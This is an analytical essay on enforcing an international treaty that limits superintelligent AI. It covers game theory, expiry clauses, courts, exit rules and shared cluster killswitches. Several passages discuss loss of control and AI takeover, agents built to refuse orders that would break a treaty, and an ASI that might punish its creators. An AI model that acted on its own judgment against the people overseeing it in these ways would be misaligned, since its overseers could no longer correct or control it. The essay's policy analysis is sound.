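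They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that nobody race and would race only if it expected others to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, on the reading that fits their argument. Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth

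2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p.

Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9 (about 11 percent), so the agreement could survive even if inspections missed a lot. Katzke and Futerman think that once political leaders understood the danger, fear of conflict might be "enforcement enough".

That depends on leaders seeing the payoffs this way. If one of them valued racing alone at 12 instead of 2, racing would always look better to that leader, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Even leaders who accept the danger may race out of distrust. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. A government concerned only with its own survival would then build the ASI.

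The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers a leader who expects a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. It accepts that some state might be reckless enough to take that bet, but argues that a determined alliance of major powers could deter even such a leader.

Persuasion has to work on every government that is able to build ASI. Suppose each of 190 governments has an independent 1 percent chance of being that reckless at some point in a decade. The chance that at least one is reckless is

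1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 85 percent.

If only ten governments have enough chips to act on it, the chance that at least one of them is reckless falls to about 10 percent. Keeping chips scarce therefore removes much of the risk that persuasion cannot.

Deterrence would have to stop the few capable governments that remained. Barnett expects that leaders frightened enough to halt their own AI work would also be frightened enough to act against someone else's. But deterrence worked unevenly under the nuclear regime, where the heaviest force was used against states that could not retaliate strongly. A nuclear power with a large stock of chips would be among the outsiders most likely to build ASI and hardest to stop. If Russia stayed out of the coalition, it might be exempt in practice even if the rule allowed no exemptions.

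### A future that almost no one chose

An exempt state might also change the world permanently without any accident. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written at the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The paper gives the rise of farming as an example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers themselves.

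If digital minds could copy and modify themselves, competition might favour those that worked hardest, until their goals had drifted far from anything people wanted. Stopping the competition later might not help, because whoever was then in charge would already have different values. A state outside the regime could start the process by handing its companies and army over to AIs with little human supervision. If it grew much faster as a result, member states might have to do the same or be overtaken.

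Assadi thinks an evolutionary future would be hard to avoid without at least one of three things: a world government, strong coordination between states, or defences so good that a society can ignore its competitors. On that view, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given that) × P(no strong defence, given both).

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the estimate is 20 percent. Even with all three at 0.25 it would be about 1.6 percent, so one would need to be very confident to dismiss the possibility. Human extinction or an AI takeover could happen first, and Assadi would lower the estimate to allow for that.

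An evolutionary future need not be bad, and Assadi does not recommend closing every refuge. A world government could prevent such a future but would raise the risk of global tyranny, so Assadi suggests that coordination between states may be more promising. Coordination can work without a ruler, as it did among the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, in the 1970s. They limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves.

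Coordination can probably also survive outsiders who gain little by staying out. A country without advanced chips puts no pressure on members to copy it, however differently it runs its schools or hospitals. Assadi's argument is therefore strongest against an exempt state that uses frontier AI to outgrow everyone else.

### Correction against disaster

A simple model with invented rates can compare the good an exempt state does with the harm. Suppose the regime has a mistaken rule, and its members have a constant 2 percent chance each year of correcting it on their own. An outside state that tries something different raises that chance to 5 percent, because members can see its results. The average wait for a correction is one divided by the annual chance, so the outside state cuts it from 50 years to 20.

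Now suppose that the outsider's AI work also causes an irrecoverable disaster at a rate of q a year. The chance that neither correction nor disaster has come by year t is e^(−(q + 0.05)t). Multiplying this by q and adding up over all future years gives the chance that disaster comes first:

∫ q e^(−(q + 0.05)t) dt, from t = 0 to ∞, = q ÷ (q + 0.05).

| Outside state | Yearly rate of correction | Average wait, ignoring disaster | Yearly rate of disaster (q) | Chance that disaster comes first |
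|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 50 years | 0 | 0 |
| One without frontier AI | 4% | 25 years | 0.05% | About 1% |
| One with frontier AI, fairly careful | 5% | 20 years | 0.5% | About 9% |
| One with frontier AI, reckless | 5% | 20 years | 5% | 50% |

Compared with having no outsider, the careful state with frontier AI shortens the time spent under a bad rule by 30 years but brings a 9 percent chance of losing everything. Few people would accept that unless the rule was terrible. The state without frontier AI shortens it by 25 years, with a risk of about 1 percent. If the rule was right, there is nothing to correct, and the outsider's AI work only adds risk. If that risk were 0.5 percent a year, the chance of disaster within a century would be about 39 percent.

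The second row is plausible for many kinds of mistake, but not for training limits that are too strict, because a state without frontier AI cannot test whether they are. If such a state added only half a percentage point to the rate of correcting that mistake, the average wait for a correction would be 40 years.

The model also treats the danger as unrelated to whether the rule is mistaken. If ASI is safe, a ban on it is a mistake and q is close to zero, so the outsider's experiments carry almost no danger. If ASI is very dangerous, q may be high, but then the ban is right. The middle rows fit a rule that is partly wrong, such as a limit low enough to block harmless medical models when the danger begins far above it. Governments would have to choose without knowing which case applied.

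The comparison changes much more if a faction captures the regime and stops all correction from inside. The rate in the first row then falls from 2 percent to zero, and the average wait for correction becomes infinite. A careful outsider with frontier AI that still added 3 percentage points would cut the wait to about 33 years, with a 14 percent chance that disaster came first. An outsider without frontier AI that added 2 points would cut it to 50 years, with about a 2 percent chance that disaster came first. Both estimates probably overstate how much the outsiders would help, because a faction that ignores evidence would change course only if someone could force it to.

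Disaster would still be possible without an outsider. A member could cheat in secret, a faction could build ASI under its own exemption, or the attempt to bring the last outsider under control could start a war. The rates would also change over time. Cheaper training would raise q every year, and the regime would become harder to correct if it grew more entrenched. If, by luck, the outside state had a small accident before a disaster, the accident might lower q by frightening everyone into taking more care.

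## Limits on enforcement that would keep the regime correctable

An outside state with frontier AI could speed up the correction of a bad rule, but in the model above it also brought a serious risk of disaster. It might be safer to limit the enforcer itself by setting what it may attack, how long its powers last, and who can stop it. A good limit would help members correct an honest mistake, still work after a faction had captured the regime, and leave little room for anyone to build dangerous AI, but few limits do well on all three.

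### Force confined to AI

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues already restricts the purpose of force. Besides the ban on regime change and annexation mentioned earlier, paragraph 5 of Article XII rules out Protective Actions that seize resources or pursue wider military aims. If members obeyed, Peru could lose a data centre but keep its parliament, newspapers and borders, and its scientists could go on arguing that the training limits were too strict. The paragraph is weaker on occupation because it forbids only permanent occupation, and foreign troops can stay for decades without anyone calling their presence permanent.

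A government that survives a strike can rebuild. The United States and Israel bombed Iran in June 2025 and were at war with it again eight months later. A coalition that could not replace a government determined to build ASI might have to attack it every few years, and one of those attacks might come too late to prevent ASI.

The restriction to AI could be weakened by changing the list of forbidden activities. Articles IV to IX set out that list, but Article II lets the technical body elaborate and modify it. Scher and colleagues want the body to have this power because researchers might otherwise invent a kind of AI that the definitions missed. A faction could use the same power against its rivals. The draft's thirty-day emergency changes would be safer if the whole membership, instead of the Council, had to vote to keep them.

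Article XII also requires force to be "necessary and proportionate", which restrains the coalition less than it seems. Anyone who simply compares expected deaths will accept a strike that kills 10,000 people if it removes a chance of human extinction greater than

10,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1 in 820,000.

Someone who put the danger anywhere near 10 percent could justify almost any attack this way. Absolute rules are harder to argue around. For example, members could promise never to strike hospitals, or always to warn a data centre's staff to leave before an attack. But an hour's warning could also let an engineer walk out with the model on a hard drive.

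Paragraph 6 requires the attacker to publish its reasons at the start or "as soon as security permits". The statement must name the AI activities and equipment under attack and the conditions for stopping. Outsiders can then check the claims, which helps catch honest mistakes. If the United States said it had bombed a hall of 20,000 AI chips, a company that had sold Peru only 2,000 could object. But the draft sets no deadline, and a state that uses secret sabotage may never publish a statement. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010.

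The Executive Council reviews each action under paragraph 9. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can demand extra monitoring of the attacker, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it. But the Council decides by consensus, and nothing in the text requires the attacker to recuse itself, so the United States could block a finding against itself. Article XI lets any member complain about misuse, and the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A non-member such as Peru has no such right and would need a member to complain on its behalf.

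### Powers that expire

Because the agreement has unlimited duration and its three-yearly conferences cannot change the text, a training limit stays in force until both governments on the Council agree to relax it. Suppose each has an independent 30 percent chance of deciding, within a decade, that the limit is mistaken. The chance that both do is 0.3², or 9 percent. If the limit instead expired after ten years unless both renewed it, either could end it, and the chance of that would be

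1 − 0.7² = 51 percent.

The sanctions the Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no end date, so lifting them took a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. Most of them lasted until 2003, long after other permanent members began wanting to ease them. Since 2000 the Council has given many of its sanctions an expiry date, so their supporters have to win a vote to keep them.

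The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a different kind of time limit. It took effect in 1970 and required a conference 25 years later, at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it forever or for one or more fixed periods. Several states without nuclear weapons had resisted giving up the bomb permanently while five others kept it. At the 1995 conference, Indonesia and some other states proposed extending the treaty 25 years at a time. The nuclear powers wanted it to be permanent, and on 11 May the conference agreed to make it so without a vote.

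In return, the members adopted a set of goals, including a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996 and a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. China tested a bomb four days later, and France announced in June that it would resume testing. The test ban opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, and the Middle East zone does not exist. The states without nuclear weapons had given up their best chance to bargain, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty run out.

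The members may still have been right to make the treaty permanent. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. If it had been due to expire in 2020, some members might have kept a weapons programme in reserve. But the episode suggests that an expiry clause in an AI regime should rule out permanent renewal, or members may trade the clause away at the first opportunity.

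An expiry date could also end a good rule. If each of the two governments had a 10 percent chance of refusing each renewal for selfish reasons, the chance of the rule surviving five renewals would be only

(0.9²)⁵ ≈ 35 percent.

States would know the date in advance and could stockpile chips for it. If a majority of all members decided, the result would depend less on any one government. This would also stop a faction that controlled both Washington and Beijing from renewing its powers on its own, though the faction could bribe or threaten smaller members.

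The rules could end gradually. If the training limit doubled every six months after a failed renewal, it would take about five years to rise a thousandfold, which would give members time to change their minds. Members could also copy the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participating government complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025.

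An AI snapback would have to be faster. At the speeds assumed earlier, a state with 10,000 H100s could in 30 days perform

10¹⁹ × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is 26 times the draft's limit for a new model. And because a single captured government could use a snapback to bring back a bad rule, each restored rule would need an expiry date of its own.

### A reviewer outside the enforcer

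Members can keep renewing a mistaken rule if nobody outside examines the evidence for it. The best-known case of outside review began in October 2001, when a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. UN members had to freeze his money, and the European Union did so without showing him any evidence. In 2005 a lower EU court ruled that it had almost no power to review the freeze, because the UN Charter prevailed over European law.

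The Court of Justice of the European Communities, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling three years later. According to its press release, *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008), the judges reviewed only the EU regulation that carried out the Security Council's resolution and claimed no authority over the resolution itself. They annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi because he had had no chance to answer the case against him. With security in mind, they accepted that officials need not warn people before freezing their money, and they left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could repair its procedure.

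EU officials then sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons and kept him on the list. He won again in July 2013. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013), the authorities must prove their reasons when the target disputes them, and they cannot withhold evidence from the judges because it is secret. The judges may give the target only a summary of sensitive material. One well-founded reason would have been enough to keep Kadi on the list, but nobody had produced evidence for any of them.

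The MIRI draft reverses the burden of proof by presuming that unauthorised training above the limit aims at ASI. Its dispute rules borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention but leave out the option of taking suitable cases to the International Court of Justice, which the convention encourages.

European judges could still affect an AI embargo. Suppose the Dutch government, following the coalition's rules, refused to let ASML sell a lithography machine to a Peruvian company. The company might challenge the refusal in a Dutch court, and the judges could demand the evidence behind it. If they ruled for the company, the treaty would remain in force, but their ruling would apply to the machine because it would be in the Netherlands. A faction in Washington or Beijing could not overrule them, although it could press the Dutch government to change the law.

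This kind of review is much too slow for a training run. Kadi waited nearly seven years for his first victory, and The Peninsula reported that the UN had lifted its own restrictions on him in 2012, before he won the second. Courts are better suited to long embargoes. A ruling that mistakenly released a lithography machine would leave years to intervene before Peru could produce many chips, but one that released 10,000 finished chips might leave only months. After a strike, judges could at least decide whether it had been justified. If the Council's members had paid into a compensation fund in a neutral country, the judges could award money to the victims without the attacker's consent.

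Kadi's first victory also helped change the UN's own procedures. European governments could not easily enforce a list that their courts might reject, and in December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from it. *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law* (Lang 2021) traces the negotiations and finds that a court was "never in the cards". But under a 2011 resolution, a name that the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after sixty days unless the whole sanctions committee agrees to keep it or a member takes the case to the full Council.

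A United Nations report counts 100 cases that had completed this process by early 2024. The committee granted 70 requests and denied 30. Some of the 70 listings may have been justified at first, because the Ombudsperson asks whether a listing is still justified and people can cut their ties. The United Nations (2024) put the total number of accepted petitions at 111 that September. In June 2025 the committee removed another name after a review (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2025).

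An Ombudsperson for an AI regime could review refusals of chips and medical exemptions in the same way, and this would add little risk of dangerous AI if the refusals stayed in force during review. However, the office would be easy to remove after a capture. Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734* notes that the UN Ombudsperson's mandate runs only until June 2027. The office will close then unless the Council renews it, but the sanctions have no end date. An AI regime could instead make its own powers lapse whenever the reviewer's mandate did. The UN Ombudsperson also covers only the list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State, and the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting* sends people on other lists to a separate "Focal Point".

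### Leaving

A state that obtained no relief from a reviewer might want to withdraw. Article XV allows this if the state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, subject to the year's notice and the surrender or disabling of chips described earlier. Under the text, cooperating with these steps helps members avoid using Article XII, which implicitly threatens force. A state that has withdrawn can still face Protective Actions if credible evidence suggests that it is pursuing ASI.

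This would do little to correct a mistake. Peru would find it much harder to use Bolivia's tactic of leaving and rejoining with an exception, because it would leave without the chips it needed to show that a rule was wrong. Article XV does not guarantee that Peru would get them back if it rejoined.

The terms are worse still if a faction has captured the regime, because a departing state must place the chips it surrenders under whatever control the Executive Council approves. Countries trying to escape the faction might therefore strengthen it. Destroying the chips would avoid that, but a better rule might let the departing state seal them in a neutral country and recover them on rejoining. Scher and colleagues mention keeping AI hardware in third countries, but as a deterrent to leaving, since others could confiscate or destroy it there.

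The coalition has good reason not to let a state leave with its chips, since the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could match the training of some of 2026's leading models in four months. A softer rule could let a departing state keep its chips under inspection, much as the ozone treaty lets non-members keep trading if they follow its rules. The state still could not test a higher training limit, but it could set its own policy on licences, prices and the use of existing models, and other countries could compare the results with their own.

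The treaty could also give collective departures more effect. The Genocide Convention ends if departures leave it with fewer than sixteen members. Under the MIRI draft, every country except the United States and China could leave, and the remaining agreement would still approve the use of force against all the others. A clause that suspended the enforcement powers when, say, a third of members gave notice of withdrawal would let small states bargain as a group. They could also use it to shut the regime down when its actions were justified, so the training limits and inspections might need to continue for a few years after the suspension.

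No exit rule would do much to constrain the two strongest members. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, though that agreement also had unlimited duration. It is hard to imagine inspectors collecting American chips if the United States decided to leave an AI agreement.

### Guarantees for people and policies outside

Article XII's ban on other uses of force covers only Protective Actions. Nothing in the draft stops members from using sanctions or the chip embargo for unrelated purposes, such as offering Peru chips in exchange for handing over a dissident. A separate article could forbid this. It could also guarantee that members will let people emigrate, and that non-members may grant asylum, publish what they like and set their own policies on everything except the listed AI activities. The draft promises asylum only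 to whistleblowers, so it would not help a scientist who thought the AI ban was too strict.

Guarantees like these would preserve much of what a refuge offers. If outsiders could buy monitored chips for hospitals and businesses, the guarantees would also make comparisons with member states fairer, because an outsider's poverty would be due less to the embargo and more to its own policies.

Emigrants could carry dangerous knowledge, but few people have it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Even if the coalition restricted travel for ten times that many people, more than 99.999 percent of humanity could still move freely. The coalition could also try to make staying attractive. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre founded in 1994 helped keep its weapons scientists employed in peaceful research, and an American law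 of 1992 offered visas to up to 750 scientists with similar skills.

Protecting free speech would leave a larger gap in enforcement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a seventh. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and once it was published, nobody could have withdrawn the idea. A guarantee might therefore protect criticism of the regime and reports of what AI systems can do, but not instructions for training better ones. A faction could abuse that exception by labelling an embarrassing result an instruction. Judges from non-member states could help decide disputed cases, though they might need to read the disputed text, which could contain the instructions the regime wants to restrict.

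These promises would last only as long as someone outside the regime could keep them. A dissident in Lima depends far more on Peru's police and border guards than on a treaty. If Peru's government relied on the coalition's chips, it might hand the dissident over without anyone formally breaking a guarantee.

### Spreading the power to stop

Most of the limits so far leave the main decisions with the same two governments. One alternative is to require enforcers who gather their own evidence to agree before using force. The United States and China would already run separate verification efforts under Article X, though either could still attack alone. Suppose each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly accusing an innocent project and a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous one. If both had to agree, they would wrongly accuse only 1 percent of innocent projects but miss 19 percent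 of dangerous ones.

A third inspectorate, perhaps from India or Europe, would improve matters. If any two of the three had to agree, the chance of a wrongful accusation would be

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent,

and the chance of missing a dangerous project would be the same. The calculation fails if the three rely on the same informants, which is partly why several governments were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. It also assumes that they have time to compare notes. An emergency exception would restore the speed but would also be the first thing a faction used.

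Article III lets the Council invite other members to its discussions but gives non-members no part in them. The coalition could at least give non-members an observer seat and a right to a published answer, which would burden it little and open almost no gap for dangerous AI. This could help it correct some honest mistakes, especially about effects that people in Washington and Beijing never see, but a faction could listen and change nothing.

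*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes giving other states more than a voice. Its Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) builds on mutual sabotage (MAIM), which Hendrycks and Khoja still defend in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Under MSADS, an international organisation would gather most advanced chips at a few sites and develop AI there. It could punish a state by cutting off its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power.

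The states would hold separate powers over the organisation. A minority of them, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off computing clusters remotely. As a last resort, a state with missiles could destroy the sites, which would be built far from cities for that reason. Scher and colleagues suggest killswitches as a simpler, optional addition, which would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

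The risk depends heavily on how many states hold the switch. At the 10 percent risk per government assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of the two killswitches ended up in hostile hands would be 19 percent. If 30 states with the same risk shared a switch that needed nine of them to use it, the chance that nine or more were hostile would be about 0.2 percent, assuming independent risks. To block its use, a faction would have to control at least 22 of the 30 states.

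Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a secret in this way. To require nine states out of 30, they would hide the code s in a curve such as

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₈x⁸,

and give each state one point on it. Any nine points determine the whole curve, and the code is its value at x = 0. With the arithmetic done suitably, eight points reveal nothing about the code. This would protect the code, but whoever held the building could still try to remove the switch, and Scher and colleagues say that tamper-resistant controls on chips need more development.

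Shared switches are useful against a faction and against rules that are too lax. They can't loosen a ban that is too strict, because the power to turn machines off does not let anyone train a forbidden model. They could make such a ban harder to relax if 30 percent of states could shut down every experiment above the old limit. MSADS carries a further risk because the organisation would continue frontier development, and a faction that seized its few sites would control most of the world's advanced chips until somebody used the switch. The post's author is unsure whether the whole approach would do more good than harm.

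### When the enforcer ignores the rules

A faction that captured the regime could break any promise in its treaty. It could occupy Lima, cancel the next renewal vote and dismiss the Ombudsperson. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of another AI treaty proposal, cites Chinese financial regulation as an example of supposedly autonomous agencies losing their independence when politics changes. Written limits would still have some use after a capture if somebody had the power to oppose the faction, since officials and soldiers could see which orders were illegal and other governments would have an agreed reason to resist.

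AI agents might also refuse orders that would break a treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes designing agents to carry out their users' instructions except where doing so would violate a chosen treaty. If a member's military drones ran on such agents, an order to annex part of Peru would fail. But the faction giving the order could retrain or replace the agents unless other states could inspect and disable them. If the treaty itself were mistaken, the agents' refusal to break it would also help preserve the mistake.

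Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, goes further and suggests that a future ASI could punish whoever created it in violation of a widely endorsed agreement. That might worry a faction planning to build ASI under its own exemption. But Manheim accepts that the ASI might not care about past agreements, and the faction would have a strong reason to build one that cared only about following the faction's orders.

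It is more reliable to ask what people outside the regime would physically hold, and how a faction could get round it.

| Limit | What others would need to hold | How a faction could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No regime change or annexation | Armed forces, or a protector with them | Attack only states that have neither |
| Expiry and renewal | Chips, money or inspectors they can withdraw | Replace what members withdraw |
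| Outside courts | Goods or money within the court's territory | Move them elsewhere beforehand |
| The right to leave | Chips that the regime cannot disable | Switch them off during the notice period |
| Asylum and free speech | Police, borders and presses of their own | Buy or threaten the host government |
| Shared off-switches | Codes and switches that still work | Build new chips without them |

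Some of these capabilities would protect a dangerous project as well as they would protect a dissident. Russia's nuclear weapons could stop a captured coalition from invading Russia, but they could also stop an honest one from closing a Russian ASI project. A private stock of chips has the same problem. The power to withhold something or switch it off carries less risk, because it can weaken the regime without helping anyone else build ASI.

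Dutch control over ASML's exports is one such power. ASML's lithography machines need spare parts and regular servicing, so a Dutch government that thought a faction had taken over the coalition could cut off both. Chip production in the faction's countries would then fall over months or years. The faction would still have all its existing chips, but it could not easily replace ASML. The Dutch government would have to keep this power when it joined the coalition, rather than hand it to the coalition's technical body.

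None of these powers can relax a ban that is too strict, but engineers could build an expiry date into the chips. The locks that enforced the training limit would open on a set day unless half the member states sent in new codes. A faction in Washington and Beijing could not prolong the ban alone, at least until it had replaced the chips, which might take several years. But the locks would also open on that day if the ban was right and members had failed to agree.
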